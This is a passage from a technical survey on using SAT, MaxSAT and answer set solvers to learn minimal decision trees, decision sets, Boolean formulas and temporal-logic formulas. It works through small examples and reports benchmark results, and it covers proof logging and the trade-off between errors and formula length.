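To describe the tree's shape, the encoding numbers the nodes from top to bottom and left to right, starting with the root as 1. Variables record which nodes are leaves and which nodes are the children of each node. The constraints say that the root is not a leaf, that a leaf has no children, that every other node has a left and a right child with consecutive numbers, and that every node except the root has exactly one parent. Since the children of node i have numbers from i+1 to 2i+1, there are few possible shapes to search. With five nodes, only two shapes are possible, because the root's children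 must be nodes 2 and 3, and one of them must be the parent of nodes 4 and 5.

The second part assigns one feature to each inner node and a class to each leaf. Examples without the feature go left, and examples with it go right. For every node j and feature r, the encoding records two facts about the path from the root, rather than following each example down the tree. The variable d0(r,j) is true if the path excludes all examples without feature r, and d1(r,j) is true if it excludes all examples with it. A node inherits these facts from its parent. In addition, d0(r,j) is true if j is the right child of a node that tests r, and d1(r,j) is true if j is the left child.

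The leaves must also separate the classes. For every leaf with class 0 and every example labelled 1, at least one feature on the path to the leaf must exclude the example, and the same holds with the classes swapped. The seven-node tree for the eight items has B at node 1, C at node 2 and A at node 3. Node 6 is a class 0 leaf and the left child of node 3, so its path is "B present, A absent". This path must exclude items 1, 2, 5 and 6. Items 1, 5 and 6 lack B, so d0(B,6) satisfies the constraint for them, and item 2 has A, so d1(A,6) satisfies it for that item.

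A greedy program can quickly build a perfect tree, which is usually not the smallest but gives an upper limit on the size. Narodytska and colleagues start with a tree from a greedy program called ITI and use the solver to look for smaller ones. Each step removes two nodes, since the number of nodes is always odd. The search stops when the solver finds that no perfect tree with N nodes exists, so the smallest has N + 2. On a benchmark called Mux6, the greedy tree had 35 nodes and the smallest had 15. For the eight items, a search that starts from the seven-node tree needs only one more run, which shows that no perfect tree with five nodes exists.

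Whether the search moves up or down in size, it ends when the solver has found a perfect tree at one size and proved that none exists at the next smaller size. If time runs out first, a downward search has still found a perfect tree, though it may not be the smallest, while an upward search has only proved that any perfect tree must be larger than the last size ruled out.

The formula for a decision set or list contains on the order of N × M × K literals, where N is the number of positions, M the number of examples and K the number of features. This is because the program writes constraint 4 for every example at every position, each time with all the features. For trees, N is the number of nodes, so the same N does not mean the same classifier. The formula for a tree has on the order of K × N² + M × N × K literals, where the first term covers the shape and paths and the second covers the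 leaves. With 1,000 examples, 50 features and N = 25, the first term is 31,250 and the second is 1.25 million, so the shape and paths add little to the formula's size.

The size of the earlier SAT encoding by Bessiere and colleagues included a term of K × N² × M², which is about 31 billion for the same numbers, and the encoding fixed the shape of the tree in advance. The new formula was roughly 18,000 times smaller than the old one on a cancer dataset, but about seven times larger on a tiny weather dataset. Even growth in proportion to M is a problem, because the formula repeats the training data for every position. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) calls the encoding's size the main limitation of the earlier methods for decision sets.

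### Paths instead of nodes

Janota and Morgado describe a tree by its paths from the root to the leaves. Their encoding represents each path as a row of steps, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The seven-node tree with B at the root has the paths 00, 01, 10 and 11. The deeper tree, which tests A, then B, then C, has the paths 000, 001, 01 and 1.

Not every collection of paths makes a tree. The paths 00 and 1, for example, leave a gap where 01 should be. The encoding prevents this by listing the paths from left to right and comparing each one with the next. The two must take the same steps until they split, where the earlier path goes left and the later one goes right. After that, the earlier path can only go right and the later one only left, until each stops. The paths 00 and 1 break this rule because 00 goes left again after the split.

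This encoding assigns classes only to paths, so it repeats the constraints on the examples about half as often as an encoding in which any node may be a leaf. Janota and Morgado also add constraints that rule out pointless trees. Every path must match at least one example, since otherwise its leaf could be removed. If a feature's value occurs in only one class, the branch for that value must end immediately in a leaf. In the eight-item table, only items labelled 1 have A, so the "present" branch of any question about A must be a leaf with class 1.

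With explicit paths, limiting the number of steps limits the depth. Minimising depth first and nodes second solved 519 of 754 benchmark problems within 1,000 seconds each, while minimising the number of nodes alone solved 458. The gap was smaller when each problem contained a larger sample of its dataset: minimising depth first solved 352 of 709 problems, and minimising nodes alone solved 339.

A likely reason is that a depth limit removes most of the possible shapes. The table compares the total number of shapes, listed by Janota and Morgado, with the number that fit within a depth of 3.

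| Nodes | Possible shapes | Shapes with depth 3 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 11 | 42 | 6 |
| 13 | 132 | 4 |
| 15 | 429 | 1 |

A tree with 31 nodes can have 9,694,845 shapes, but only one has a depth of 4. Limiting the depth also shortens the rows. Eight paths need seven steps each if the depth is unlimited, because the tree might be a single long chain, but only three if the depth is at most 3. However, the result proves only that no shallower tree is perfect and that no perfect tree of the same depth has fewer nodes. A deeper perfect tree with fewer nodes may still exist.

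Janota and Morgado also tried running the solver once for each possible upper part of the tree, so that each run had fewer tree shapes to search. This solved somewhat more problems when they minimised the number of nodes, but fewer when their first goal was to minimise depth.

### Symmetry breaking

The order of rules in a decision set does not matter, and neither does the order of literals within a rule. The encoding places them in a row of positions, however, so it can represent the same decision set in many ways. The decision set for the eight items has four rules, which can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Three of the rules have two literals, which can appear in either order, so each order of the rules allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements of literals. The encoding therefore has 24 × 8 = 192 solutions that describe the same decision set.

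Extra copies do little harm when a solution exists, since the solver needs only one of them. They do more harm when no solution exists. A clause learned about positions 1 and 2 does not apply to positions 6 and 7, so the solver may have to refute the same combination of rules in many arrangements.

*Symmetry breaking* adds constraints that exclude some of the copies while keeping at least one of each classifier. For example, the encoding could require the features within a rule to be in alphabetical order. For each pair of neighbouring positions, it would include clauses such as ¬s(j,C) ∨ ¬s(j+1,B), which forbids B directly after C. This allows the rule ¬B ∧ C but excludes C ∧ ¬B, and it reduces the 192 copies to 24. Ordering the rules as well could reduce the 24 to one.

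Solving each class separately also removes duplicate solutions that differ only in arrangement. The rules for class 1 have only four arrangements, and those for class 0 have eight. Yu and colleagues tried further symmetry-breaking constraints for decision sets and lists, but these made no significant difference. They note that their encodings still contain considerable symmetry and that reducing it deserves more work.

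Tree encodings break symmetries by convention. If either branch could stand for "present", each of the three inner nodes in the seven-node tree could have its branches swapped, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 drawings of the same tree. Narodytska and colleagues allow only one of them by always putting "absent" on the left. They also add constraints that follow from the others but let the solver detect dead ends earlier. In the seven-node tree, for example, the children of node 3 can be nodes 4 and 5 or nodes 6 and 7. Once the solver has made node 2 a leaf, only 4 and 5 are possible, and an explicit constraint stops it from trying 6 and 7. Such constraints sped up their solver by 10% to 50%.

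### Checking the solver's "no"

Anyone can check a classifier that the solver finds by running it on the training table. But if the solver reports that no smaller classifier exists, there is nothing to run, and a bug in the solver could produce a false proof of minimality. Modern solvers can therefore write a proof log, which *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes as the list of clauses that the solver deduced, in order, ending with the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals, so it can never be true. A separate program, the proof checker, then verifies every step.

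A log of only two lines, the clause ¬p and the empty clause, proves that the five clauses ¬p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r, ¬q ∨ ¬r, p ∨ s and p ∨ ¬s have no solution. To check the first line, the checker assumes p is true and follows the forced values until they contradict each other. It then adds ¬p to the list and reaches a second contradiction without any assumption, which confirms the empty clause. The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than a solver.

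This check is called *reverse unit propagation*. The widely used DRAT format extends it with lines that delete clauses the proof no longer needs, which saves the checker time. A later format, LRAT, adds hints that identify the relevant clauses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now be faster than solving the problem with CaDiCaL, a leading solver that Janota and Morgado also used. Some checkers are formally verified, which means a mathematical proof shows that they accept only correct logs.

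Proof logs are standard practice among solver developers. The annual SAT Competition has required them in its tracks for unsolvable problems since 2013 (SAT Competition, *Certified UNSAT*). In the 2026 competition, every solver in the main track had to write one whenever it reported that a problem had no solution (SAT Competition, *Output Format*).

The main drawback of these proofs is their length. A few proof logs in the 2014 competition exceeded 100 gigabytes, and *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. It adds that in the worst case the length can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. One response is to check the proof while the solver is still running. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026)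 announces the first formally verified program that does this for many solvers working in parallel and sharing their learned clauses.

MaxSAT solvers need a different kind of log, because they must prove that a solution is optimal. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a system called VeriPB, which reasons with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. When the solver finds a solution, it adds an inequality to the log that requires a better one. If the contradiction 0 ≥ 1 can then be derived, the solution was optimal. For the eight items, the added inequality would require the decision set to use at most 10 positions.

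VeriPB also helps with symmetry breaking. A constraint such as alphabetical order excludes genuine solutions, so it cannot be deduced from the other constraints. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) reports that an extension of VeriPB was the first system to efficiently log symmetry breaking of any kind. Such logging matters when the solver breaks the symmetries itself. If the learning program writes the constraints into the encoding, the checker accepts them as part of the problem.

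For the same reason, a proof log cannot reveal a mistake in the encoding. If a programmer left the term s(j,H) out of constraint 4, examples would not return to the row when a new rule begins. Only the first rule could then match anything, and one rule can never classify both classes correctly. The solver would report "no solution" for the eight items at every size, including 11, and the checker would confirm each report.

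## Allowing errors to keep the formula short

A perfect classifier exists only if all rows with identical features have the same label, and many real tables don't meet this condition. Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, found that some identical rows had different labels in 147 of 690 public datasets for anomaly detection, the task of picking out unusual cases. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found 18 such conflicts in a table of 7,043 telephone customers, where the label records whether the customer left the company.

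Identical rows with different labels force every formula to make some errors, because a formula gives identical rows the same answer. If three identical applicants got a loan and two did not, every formula misclassifies at least two of them. Adding up the count of the rarer label in each group of identical rows gives the minimum number of errors for the whole table, which is at least 18 for the telephone customers. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) uses this minimum to cut off parts of a search early. Binarisation can only raise the minimum, because it makes more rows identical. The minimum is the same for every formula over the same features, so it doesn't affect which of two formulas fits better.

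Even a formula that fits the data perfectly may be the wrong one, because some labels are mistakes. If each label in a table of 1,000 rows independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. A perfect classifier would therefore almost certainly reproduce at least one mistake.

Suppose item 7 of the eight-item table had been wrongly labeled 1 instead of 0. The smallest perfect formula would then be A ∨ ¬(B ∨ (D ∧ E)), with eight symbols instead of six. D and E, which were irrelevant before, have replaced C. If one error is allowed, the smallest formula is A ∨ ¬B, which is shorter but still reproduces the wrong label of item 7 and misclassifies item 8, whose label is correct. Eight rows are too few to show which label is wrong.

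With more rows, minimising errors works better than this example suggests, provided the labelling mistakes are random. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the standard result that if each label flips with probability η, below one half, a formula with true error rate e disagrees with a fraction η + e(1 − 2η) of the noisy labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, a formula that is always right shows 20% errors and one that is wrong 10% of the time shows 26%. The better formula still shows fewer errors, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many rows to detect it. The result assumes that every row is equally likely to be mislabelled, which is false if, for example, experts find some cases harder to label than others.

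### A price on length

A sparse classifier minimises a sum of two terms, the number of training errors and the size multiplied by a price λ. The price is the number of errors that one more unit of size must remove to be worth having. For the eight items, with size in symbols, only three combinations of size and errors matter:

| Formula | Symbols | Errors | Cost | Cheapest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
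| A | 1 | 2 (items 5 and 6) | 2 + λ | λ above 1/2 |
| A ∨ C | 3 | 1 (item 4) | 1 + 3λ | λ from 1/3 to 1/2 |
| A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) | 6 | 0 | 6λ | λ below 1/3 |

The single feature A has a lower objective value than the six-symbol formula when 2 + λ < 6λ, which means λ > 0.4. At λ = 0.4, both have a value of 2.4, but A ∨ C has a value of 2.2. A has the lowest value of any formula only when λ exceeds 0.5, and it is then tied with the single feature C, which also makes two errors.

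The unit of size matters here too. If λ is a penalty per literal, the three formulas have total penalties of 2 + λ, 1 + 2λ and 3λ, which all equal 3 when λ is 1. The perfect formula has the lowest total when λ is below 1, and A has the lowest when λ is above 1, so A ∨ C is never the only formula with the lowest total.

Yu and colleagues turn this objective into a MaxSAT problem by loosening their encoding for perfect decision sets. They add a variable m(i) that is true if example i is misclassified, and they rewrite the two constraints that forced every example to get a correct label:

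- If an example still matches at a label, the label is right or the example is an error: (s(j,H) ∧ v(i,j)) → (t(j) = c(i) ∨ m(i)).
- Every example matches at one label or more, or it is an error: m(i) ∨ ⋁ⱼ (s(j,H) ∧ v(i,j)).

These remain hard clauses, like the rest of the encoding. The soft clauses express the objective. Each example contributes the clause ¬m(i) with weight 1, and each position contributes the clause "position j is unused" with weight Λ. Maximising the satisfied weight therefore minimises the number of errors plus Λ for every position in use, and the solver proves that no decision set within the available positions has a lower total.

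Λ is the penalty for each literal or class label, measured in whole errors. Yu and colleagues compute it as λ × M, rounded up, where M is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.005, an extra literal or class label has to correct more than five errors to lower the total of errors and penalties. On a tiny table, rounding mostly determines Λ. For the eight items Λ is at least 1, and the decision set with the lowest total is a single rule without conditions that predicts the same class for everyone. At Λ = 1 its total is 5, from one class label and four errors, against 11 for the perfect decision set.

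Yu and colleagues tested λ at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.5, even the shortest rule that uses a feature, with one literal and one label, carries the same penalty as misclassifying every example. The optimal classifier therefore never uses a feature at that value, which probably helps explain why this setting finished 1,024 of the 1,065 benchmark problems, more than any other solver-based method in the comparison.

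Methods also differ in how they count errors. When Yu and colleagues solve each class separately, an example counts once if its own class's rules miss it and once more if another class's rules catch it. Vidal and Ferry describe an integer-programming method (one that uses linear inequalities over whole numbers) that counts a wrongly accepted example once for every rule that accepts it. This method has no penalty and instead minimises errors under a fixed cap on total complexity. Cheng and colleagues use both a penalty and a cap.

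### MLIC: a fixed number of clauses

Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, learn a formula in conjunctive normal form with a number of clauses that the user chooses in advance. They minimise the number of literals plus λ times the number of errors, so a large λ gives a longer and more accurate formula. In Yu and colleagues' objective, a large λ has the opposite effect.

The encoding has one variable b(l,j) for each clause l and each column j, which is true if clause l contains that column. A clause can contain only columns, so ¬B needs its own column, and the eight-item table grows from five columns to ten. Two clauses therefore need 20 of these variables. Each example i also gets a noise variable η(i), and the hard constraints require the formula to give the example its label unless η(i) is true. The soft clauses are ¬η(i) with weight λ and ¬b(l,j) with weight 1.

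For an example labelled 1, every clause must contain something that the example has. Item 5 has C and E and lacks A, B and D, so for clause 1 the solver receives

η(5) ∨ b(1,¬A) ∨ b(1,¬B) ∨ b(1,C) ∨ b(1,¬D) ∨ b(1,E)

and the same again for clause 2. For an example labelled 0, at least one clause must be false, and Malioutov and Meel add helper variables for this. For item 4, z(4,1) means that clause 1 is false for the item. The solver receives η(4) ∨ z(4,1) ∨ z(4,2), along with clauses that let z(4,1) be true only if clause 1 contains none of ¬A, B, C, ¬D and E, the five literals that hold for item 4.

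With two clauses, the cheapest formula for the eight items depends on λ as follows:

| Price per error | Formula | Literals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | two empty clauses, always false | 0 | 4 |
| 2/3 to 2 | C ∧ ¬B | 2 | 1 (item 2) |
| above 2 | (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B) | 4 | 0 |

The formula must have exactly the specified number of clauses, and an empty clause is always false, so A alone would have to be written as A ∧ A. That version has two literals and two errors, so it is never chosen.

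To learn a DNF, Malioutov and Meel swap the two labels, learn a CNF and negate the result. For the eight items with swapped labels, the smallest perfect CNF is ¬A ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), and its negation is the familiar A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B). This has three literals, one fewer than the direct CNF, so trying both forms can give a shorter formula. Users can also adjust the weights to lower the penalty for using features they trust, or to penalize false alarms more than misses if false alarms concern them more.

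Malioutov and Meel prove that raising λ never shortens the formula and never adds errors. Suppose R₁ minimizes the objective, formula length plus λ times the number of errors, at penalty λ₁, and R₂ minimizes it at a higher penalty λ₂. Let E₁ and E₂ be their error counts. The objective for R₁ is no larger than for R₂ at λ₁, and the reverse holds at λ₂. Adding these two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(E₂ − E₁) ≤ 0, so E₂ is at most E₁. The inequality at λ₁ then implies that R₁ is no longer than R₂. The proof applies only to optimal formulas, but in the experiments the solver reached its 2,000-second limit on five of nine datasets and returned the best formula it had found.

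Those formulas were often much shorter than the ones from RIPPER, a greedy rule learner. On the TomsHardware dataset, the median MLIC formula had 4 literals and the median RIPPER formula had 57.5, with accuracies of 96.9% and 96.8%. RIPPER's rules were shorter on two small datasets, and RIPPER was clearly more accurate on the Adult dataset (85.2% against 75.5%). Malioutov and Meel tried λ at 1 and 10, one to three clauses, and both normal forms, and reported the best cross-validation score among these twelve settings. Reporting the best of several scores slightly overstates accuracy, although they treated the competing methods the same way. A successor, IMLI, learns from the data one portion at a time.

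### Free-form formulas in answer set programming

Fixing the number of clauses rules out nested formulas. Jaakkola and colleagues, a group at Tampere University, allow any nesting in their 2023 program. It writes a formula as a row of symbols in reverse Polish notation, which puts each connective after the parts it joins and so needs no brackets. The formula A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) becomes

C, B, ¬, ∧, A, ∨

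One reads the row from left to right with a stack, a pile in which only the top entries are accessible. Each feature goes on top. The symbol ¬ replaces the top entry with its negation, and ∧ and ∨ replace the top two entries with their combination. The last two columns show the truth value of the top entry after each step for items 4 and 5, which differ only in B.

| Symbol | Stack afterwards, top entry last | Item 4 | Item 5 |
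|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 1 | 1 |
| B | C, B | 1 | 0 |
| ¬ | C, ¬B | 0 | 1 |
| ∧ | C ∧ ¬B | 0 | 1 |
| A | C ∧ ¬B, A | 0 | 0 |
| ∨ | A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) | 0 | 1 |

Some rows of symbols are not formulas. The row C, ∧, A fails at the second symbol because ∧ needs two entries and the stack has only one, and the row C, B, ¬ ends with two entries instead of one. The program catches both faults by counting entries. A feature adds one, ¬ leaves the count unchanged, and ∧ and ∨ each remove one, so the count for the valid row above runs 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1. The final count has to be 1. The program also limits the stack to three entries. This rules out little, because the two sides of "and" and "or" can be swapped to use less of the stack. Even with swapping, the shortest formula that needs a fourth entry has eight features and 15 symbols.

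The user sets a maximum length, and the program numbers the positions from 1 up to that length. The solver chooses how many positions to use, leaving any unused ones at the start, and fills each used position with a feature or a connective. For every row of the data, the program works out whether each position is true. A position that holds a feature takes its value from the row. If a position holds "or", one rule forbids it from being true when both its parts are false, and two more forbid it from being false when either part is true. An example is an error if the value at the last position differs from its label.

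The solver minimises errors first and length second, so it never accepts an extra error to shorten a formula that is already within the maximum length. That maximum sets the trade-off between errors and length, as the weights do in MaxSAT. For the eight items, the solver returns either A or C with a limit of 1 or 2, A ∨ C with a limit of 3, 4 or 5, and the perfect formula with a limit of 6 or more.

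Jaakkola and colleagues also add symmetry-breaking constraints, since C, B, ∧ and B, C, ∧ describe the same formula. There are still many candidates. Kuusisto and Janhunen (2023), in *Explaining with Short Boolean Formulas in Practice*, counted about 17 billion for the German credit data at a maximum length of nine symbols.

In the 2023 study, Jaakkola and colleagues chose the formula length by hand. They split each dataset in half, found the best formula of each length on one half, and plotted its errors on both halves. They then picked the length at which errors on the second half stopped falling, which was 6 symbols for the credit data, 8 for breast cancer and 7 for radar signals. Because they used the second half both to choose the length and to measure the reported error rates, those rates are probably a little too low.

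### Choosing thresholds during the search

The 2023 program split every numeric column at its median before the search began. In 2024, Jaakkola and colleagues made the choice of split point part of the search by using difference logic, an extension of answer set programming that handles constraints of the form x − y ≤ k over whole numbers.

Each numeric column gets one whole-number variable, the threshold p. Suppose the column is age, with values from 21 to 81. The feature "age at least p" is true for a 27-year-old exactly when p ≤ 27, and for a 50-year-old exactly when p ≤ 50. If the solver makes the feature false for the 27-year-old and true for the 50-year-old, p must lie between 28 and 50. The opposite assignment would require p to be at least 51 and at most 27, so the solver detects a contradiction and learns a clause that rules out the combination. The alternative is to create a yes/no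 column for every age in the data, up to 61 of them, before the search starts.

Only the order of the values matters, so the program can multiply decimals by a power of ten to make them whole numbers. If nobody in the training data is between 28 and 49, every threshold from 28 to 50 gives the same training errors, and the solver returns the smallest, 28. A new applicant aged 30 then falls on the same side of the threshold as a 50-year-old, though nothing in the data supports that.

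Each column has one threshold for the whole formula, so this version cannot express "aged 25 to 60". The interval version replaces p with a lower and an upper limit and requires the lower limit to be at most the upper limit.

### When to stop lengthening the formula

The 2024 program also chooses the length automatically. It sets aside 30% of its data as a validation set and proceeds as follows:

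1. Starting with a maximum length of 1, find the most accurate formula on the other 70% of the data.
2. Measure that formula's accuracy on the validation set.
3. Raise the maximum by one symbol and repeat, until the validation accuracy has been below the best so far twice in a row.
4. Take the shortest length that reached the best validation accuracy.
5. Put the two parts of the data back together and find the most accurate formula within that length.

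Suppose the validation accuracies for lengths 1 to 6 are 70%, 70%, 74%, 74%, 73% and 72%. The program stops after length 6 and selects length 3. The fourth step of the published description compares the formulas with the second-to-last one, which has an accuracy of 73% here. This is presumably a mistake, since the rule for runs that hit the time limit uses the best accuracy.

The final search uses all the available data, but it produces a formula that was never tested on the validation set. Its features and thresholds may both differ from those of the formula that passed validation. Jaakkola and colleagues suspect that the new thresholds sometimes overfit, and suggest carrying over more from the validated formula.

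Stopping after two poor results can end the search too early, because accuracy doesn't always rise to one peak and then fall. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, the shortest perfect formula has eight symbols, such as (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(x ∧ y). Formulas with three to seven symbols reach only about 75% accuracy if all four combinations are equally common. If the formulas of lengths 4 and 5 use irrelevant features that happen to fit the training part, and so do worse on the validation set, the program stops before it gets to length 8.

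### A price or a validation set

Trading errors against formula length requires someone to decide how many errors a literal must correct to be included. Malioutov and Meel's λ ignores the number of examples, so at λ = 1 a literal has to correct more than one error whether the table has 190 rows or 50,000. Yu and colleagues' λ is a share of the examples, so at λ = 0.005 a literal has to correct about 0.5% of them, which is 250 errors in the larger table.

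A penalty per symbol can also skip a useful length. Suppose the best formulas with 3, 5 and 7 symbols make 100, 90 and 40 errors. The five-symbol formula beats the three-symbol one only if the penalty is below 5 errors per symbol, and beats the seven-symbol one only if the penalty is above 25, so no penalty selects it. Raising a length limit step by step finds all three formulas, which matters if a reader can cope with five symbols but not seven.

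Using a validation set avoids having to decide how many errors a shorter formula is worth, but it uses up data and gives noisy results. Ten-fold testing on the 1,000 credit applications leaves 900 rows, of which 270 go into the validation set. An accuracy of 74% measured on 270 rows has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a one-point drop, which counts towards stopping, may be due to chance. The method also relies on the validation rows resembling future cases, and it treats all errors as equally serious unless the user changes the measure.

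In practice the two approaches overlap, because researchers often choose the penalty λ with held-out data, as Malioutov and Meel did. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) supports this for regression trees, which predict numbers. It shows that when λ is chosen on a validation set, the error still shrinks at the optimal rate as the data grow.

van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared ways of setting the size of optimal decision trees in a study of 109 real datasets. Earlier researchers had variously tuned a price per node, the depth, or the depth and the number of nodes together, and some had not tuned anything. van der Linden and colleagues found that tuning the size was essential for accuracy but that the choice of method usually made little difference to it. The method did affect how large the trees were and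 how long the search took, and for a classifier that people are meant to read, the size of the result matters as well as its accuracy.

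## Smallest formulas for sequences and for relations

Some data do not fit a table with one row per case. A computer log is a sequence of steps, and whether a run went well may depend on their order. A family tree consists of relations between people, which a fixed set of columns cannot capture. For such data, solver-based learners write the formula in a different logical language but still search for the smallest one that fits.

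### Formulas about time

A *trace* is a sequence of time steps, each with its own yes/no features. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces by adding four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- X a: a holds at the next step.
- F a ("eventually"): a holds now or at some later step.
- G a ("always"): a holds now and at every later step.
- a U b ("until"): b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that.

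For example, G(request → F reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply, where → stands for "if … then". Engineers use such formulas to specify how software and machines should behave. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call writing them by hand tedious and error-prone, which is a reason to learn them from recorded runs.

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, look for the smallest formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. They define size as the number of different subformulas, so a part that occurs twice counts once. The formula (a U G b) ∨ X(G b) has eight symbols but size 6, because G b and b each occur twice. The size is also the number of nodes in the formula's *syntax graph*, which has one node for each different subformula and arrows from each node to its parts.

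Without a preference for small formulas, the problem would be easy. For any positive and negative trace, we can write a formula that separates them at the first step where they differ. Combining these formulas for all pairs gives one that fits the whole sample but merely memorises the traces.

### The SAT method on four traces

Suppose a printer log has two good runs and two bad ones, each with three steps:

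| Trace | Label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | queued | queued | printing |
| 2 | good | printing | – | – |
| 3 | bad | queued | – | printing |
| 4 | bad | queued | queued | queued |

In trace 3 the job drops out of the queue before it prints, and in trace 4 it never prints.

For a given size n, Neider and Gavran's encoding describes an unknown syntax graph with n nodes. Some variables give each node a label, which is either a feature or one of eight operators (∧, ∨, ¬, →, X, F, G and U). Others record the node's left and right parts, which must have lower numbers than the node itself. The rest record whether each node's subformula is true at each step of each trace. For n = 3 and the four traces above, the encoding has 30 label variables, 6 for the parts and 36 for the truth values.

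The constraints tie each node's truth values to its label. If node 3 has the label F and node 2 as its operand, node 3 must be true at a step exactly when node 2 is true at that step or a later one. The last node stands for the whole formula, so it must be true at step 1 of every good trace and false at step 1 of every bad one.

The search starts at n = 1 and raises n by one after each "no solution", so the first formula it finds is a smallest one. For the printer log, a formula needs the values 1, 1, 0, 0 at step 1 of the four traces. No formula of size 1 or 2 has them:

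| Formula | Trace 1 (good) | Trace 2 (good) | Trace 3 (bad) | Trace 4 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queued | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| printing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬queued | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬printing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X queued | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X printing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F queued | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F printing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G queued | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G printing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **queued U printing** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

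The other formulas of size 2 join a feature to itself, as in "queued and queued", and give either the same feature or a constant. At size 3 the solver finds "queued until printing". Its truth values over the three steps are 111 for trace 1, 100 for trace 2, 001 for trace 3 and 000 for trace 4. In trace 3 the formula is true only at the last step, because the job is neither queued nor printing at step 2.

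Each trace in Neider and Gavran's experiments has a beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, so the solver only needs truth values for the beginning and one round of the loop.

Time makes the search harder in two ways. First, it increases the number of possible formulas. With five features, there are 5,505 different formulas of six symbols using "and", "or" and "not", but 149,120 using the eight operators. Second, the encoding grows with the cube of both the formula's size and the length of each trace, mainly because "until" refers to every step between two points.

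Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples that they generated from common LTL patterns, with ten steps per trace. It often timed out when a sample had more than 2,000 steps in total (about 200 traces). Their faster variant runs the solver on small random subsets of the traces and uses the resulting formulas as tests in a greedily built decision tree. With three positive and three negative traces per subset, it never timed out. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones, though about 70% were the same size.

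They also tried the exact method on a real protocol, in which three computers elect a leader by exchanging messages. In one run, the computers ended up committed to different leaders. Neider and Gavran produced 20 reorderings of this run and 20 of a successful one, and the solver returned

¬recv(2,1) U comm(1)

The formula means that computer 1 received no message from computer 2 before it committed to a leader. This is the difference between the two runs, and it points to the cause of the disagreement. However, all 40 traces come from only two runs, and Neider and Gavran say the experiment took considerable manual work.

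### Longer traces and larger formulas

Many later learners build formulas without calling a SAT solver. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) introduces *Scarlet*, which leaves out the "until" operator. It looks for short patterns, such as "first a, later b", and combines them with "and" and "or". Scarlet found formulas ten times as large as earlier methods could, though not always the smallest ones that fit the data.

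In *LTL learning on GPUs*, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) use graphics processors to test huge numbers of formulas in parallel. Their program starts with the features and combines formulas into larger ones. It stores a formula's truth values on one trace as a row of bits, so it can compute X by shifting the row one place to the left. To compute F, it combines the row with a copy shifted one place to the left, using "or", then repeats this on the result with shifts of 2, 4 and so on. The row 00001 becomes 00011, then 01111, then 11111. A trace of 64 steps needs only six of these combinations.

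This learner was on average at least 46 times faster than earlier ones and handled at least 2,048 times as many traces. The tests used up to 131,072 traces of each kind, with formulas of at most about 20 symbols. To save memory, the program sometimes discards a formula that it would have needed later, and it splits large samples into parts and joins the results. Either step can make the final formula longer than necessary.

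*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a program that runs on an ordinary processor. Bolt first tries all formulas of up to eight symbols in order of size, keeping only one from each group with identical truth values on the traces. The first formula that fits is therefore a smallest one. If none fits, Bolt combines the stored formulas using only "and" and "or". This takes just one bit per formula and trace, the truth value at step 1, and Bolt keeps the 100 most promising combinations of each size. If it finds no fit with up to 70 symbols, it splits the traces into groups and joins the formulas it finds for them. This second phase does not guarantee the smallest formula.

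Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 learning problems with 5, 20 or 100 traces of each kind and 16, 32 or 64 steps per trace. Within 60 seconds per problem, Bolt solved 14,374 and Scarlet 11,468. On a family of 1,800 problems that suits Scarlet's restricted language, Scarlet solved 1,304 and Bolt 1,082. On 500 problems with one positive trace and many near-copies of it as negatives, Bolt solved 304 and Scarlet 3. The GPU program cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more. On the remaining 11,038 problems, it solved 10,948 and Bolt 10,259.

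Bolt's formulas were on average 1% larger than the smallest that any of the compared programs found. This gives little indication of how close they were to the true minimum on hard problems, where no program proved that its formula was the smallest possible.

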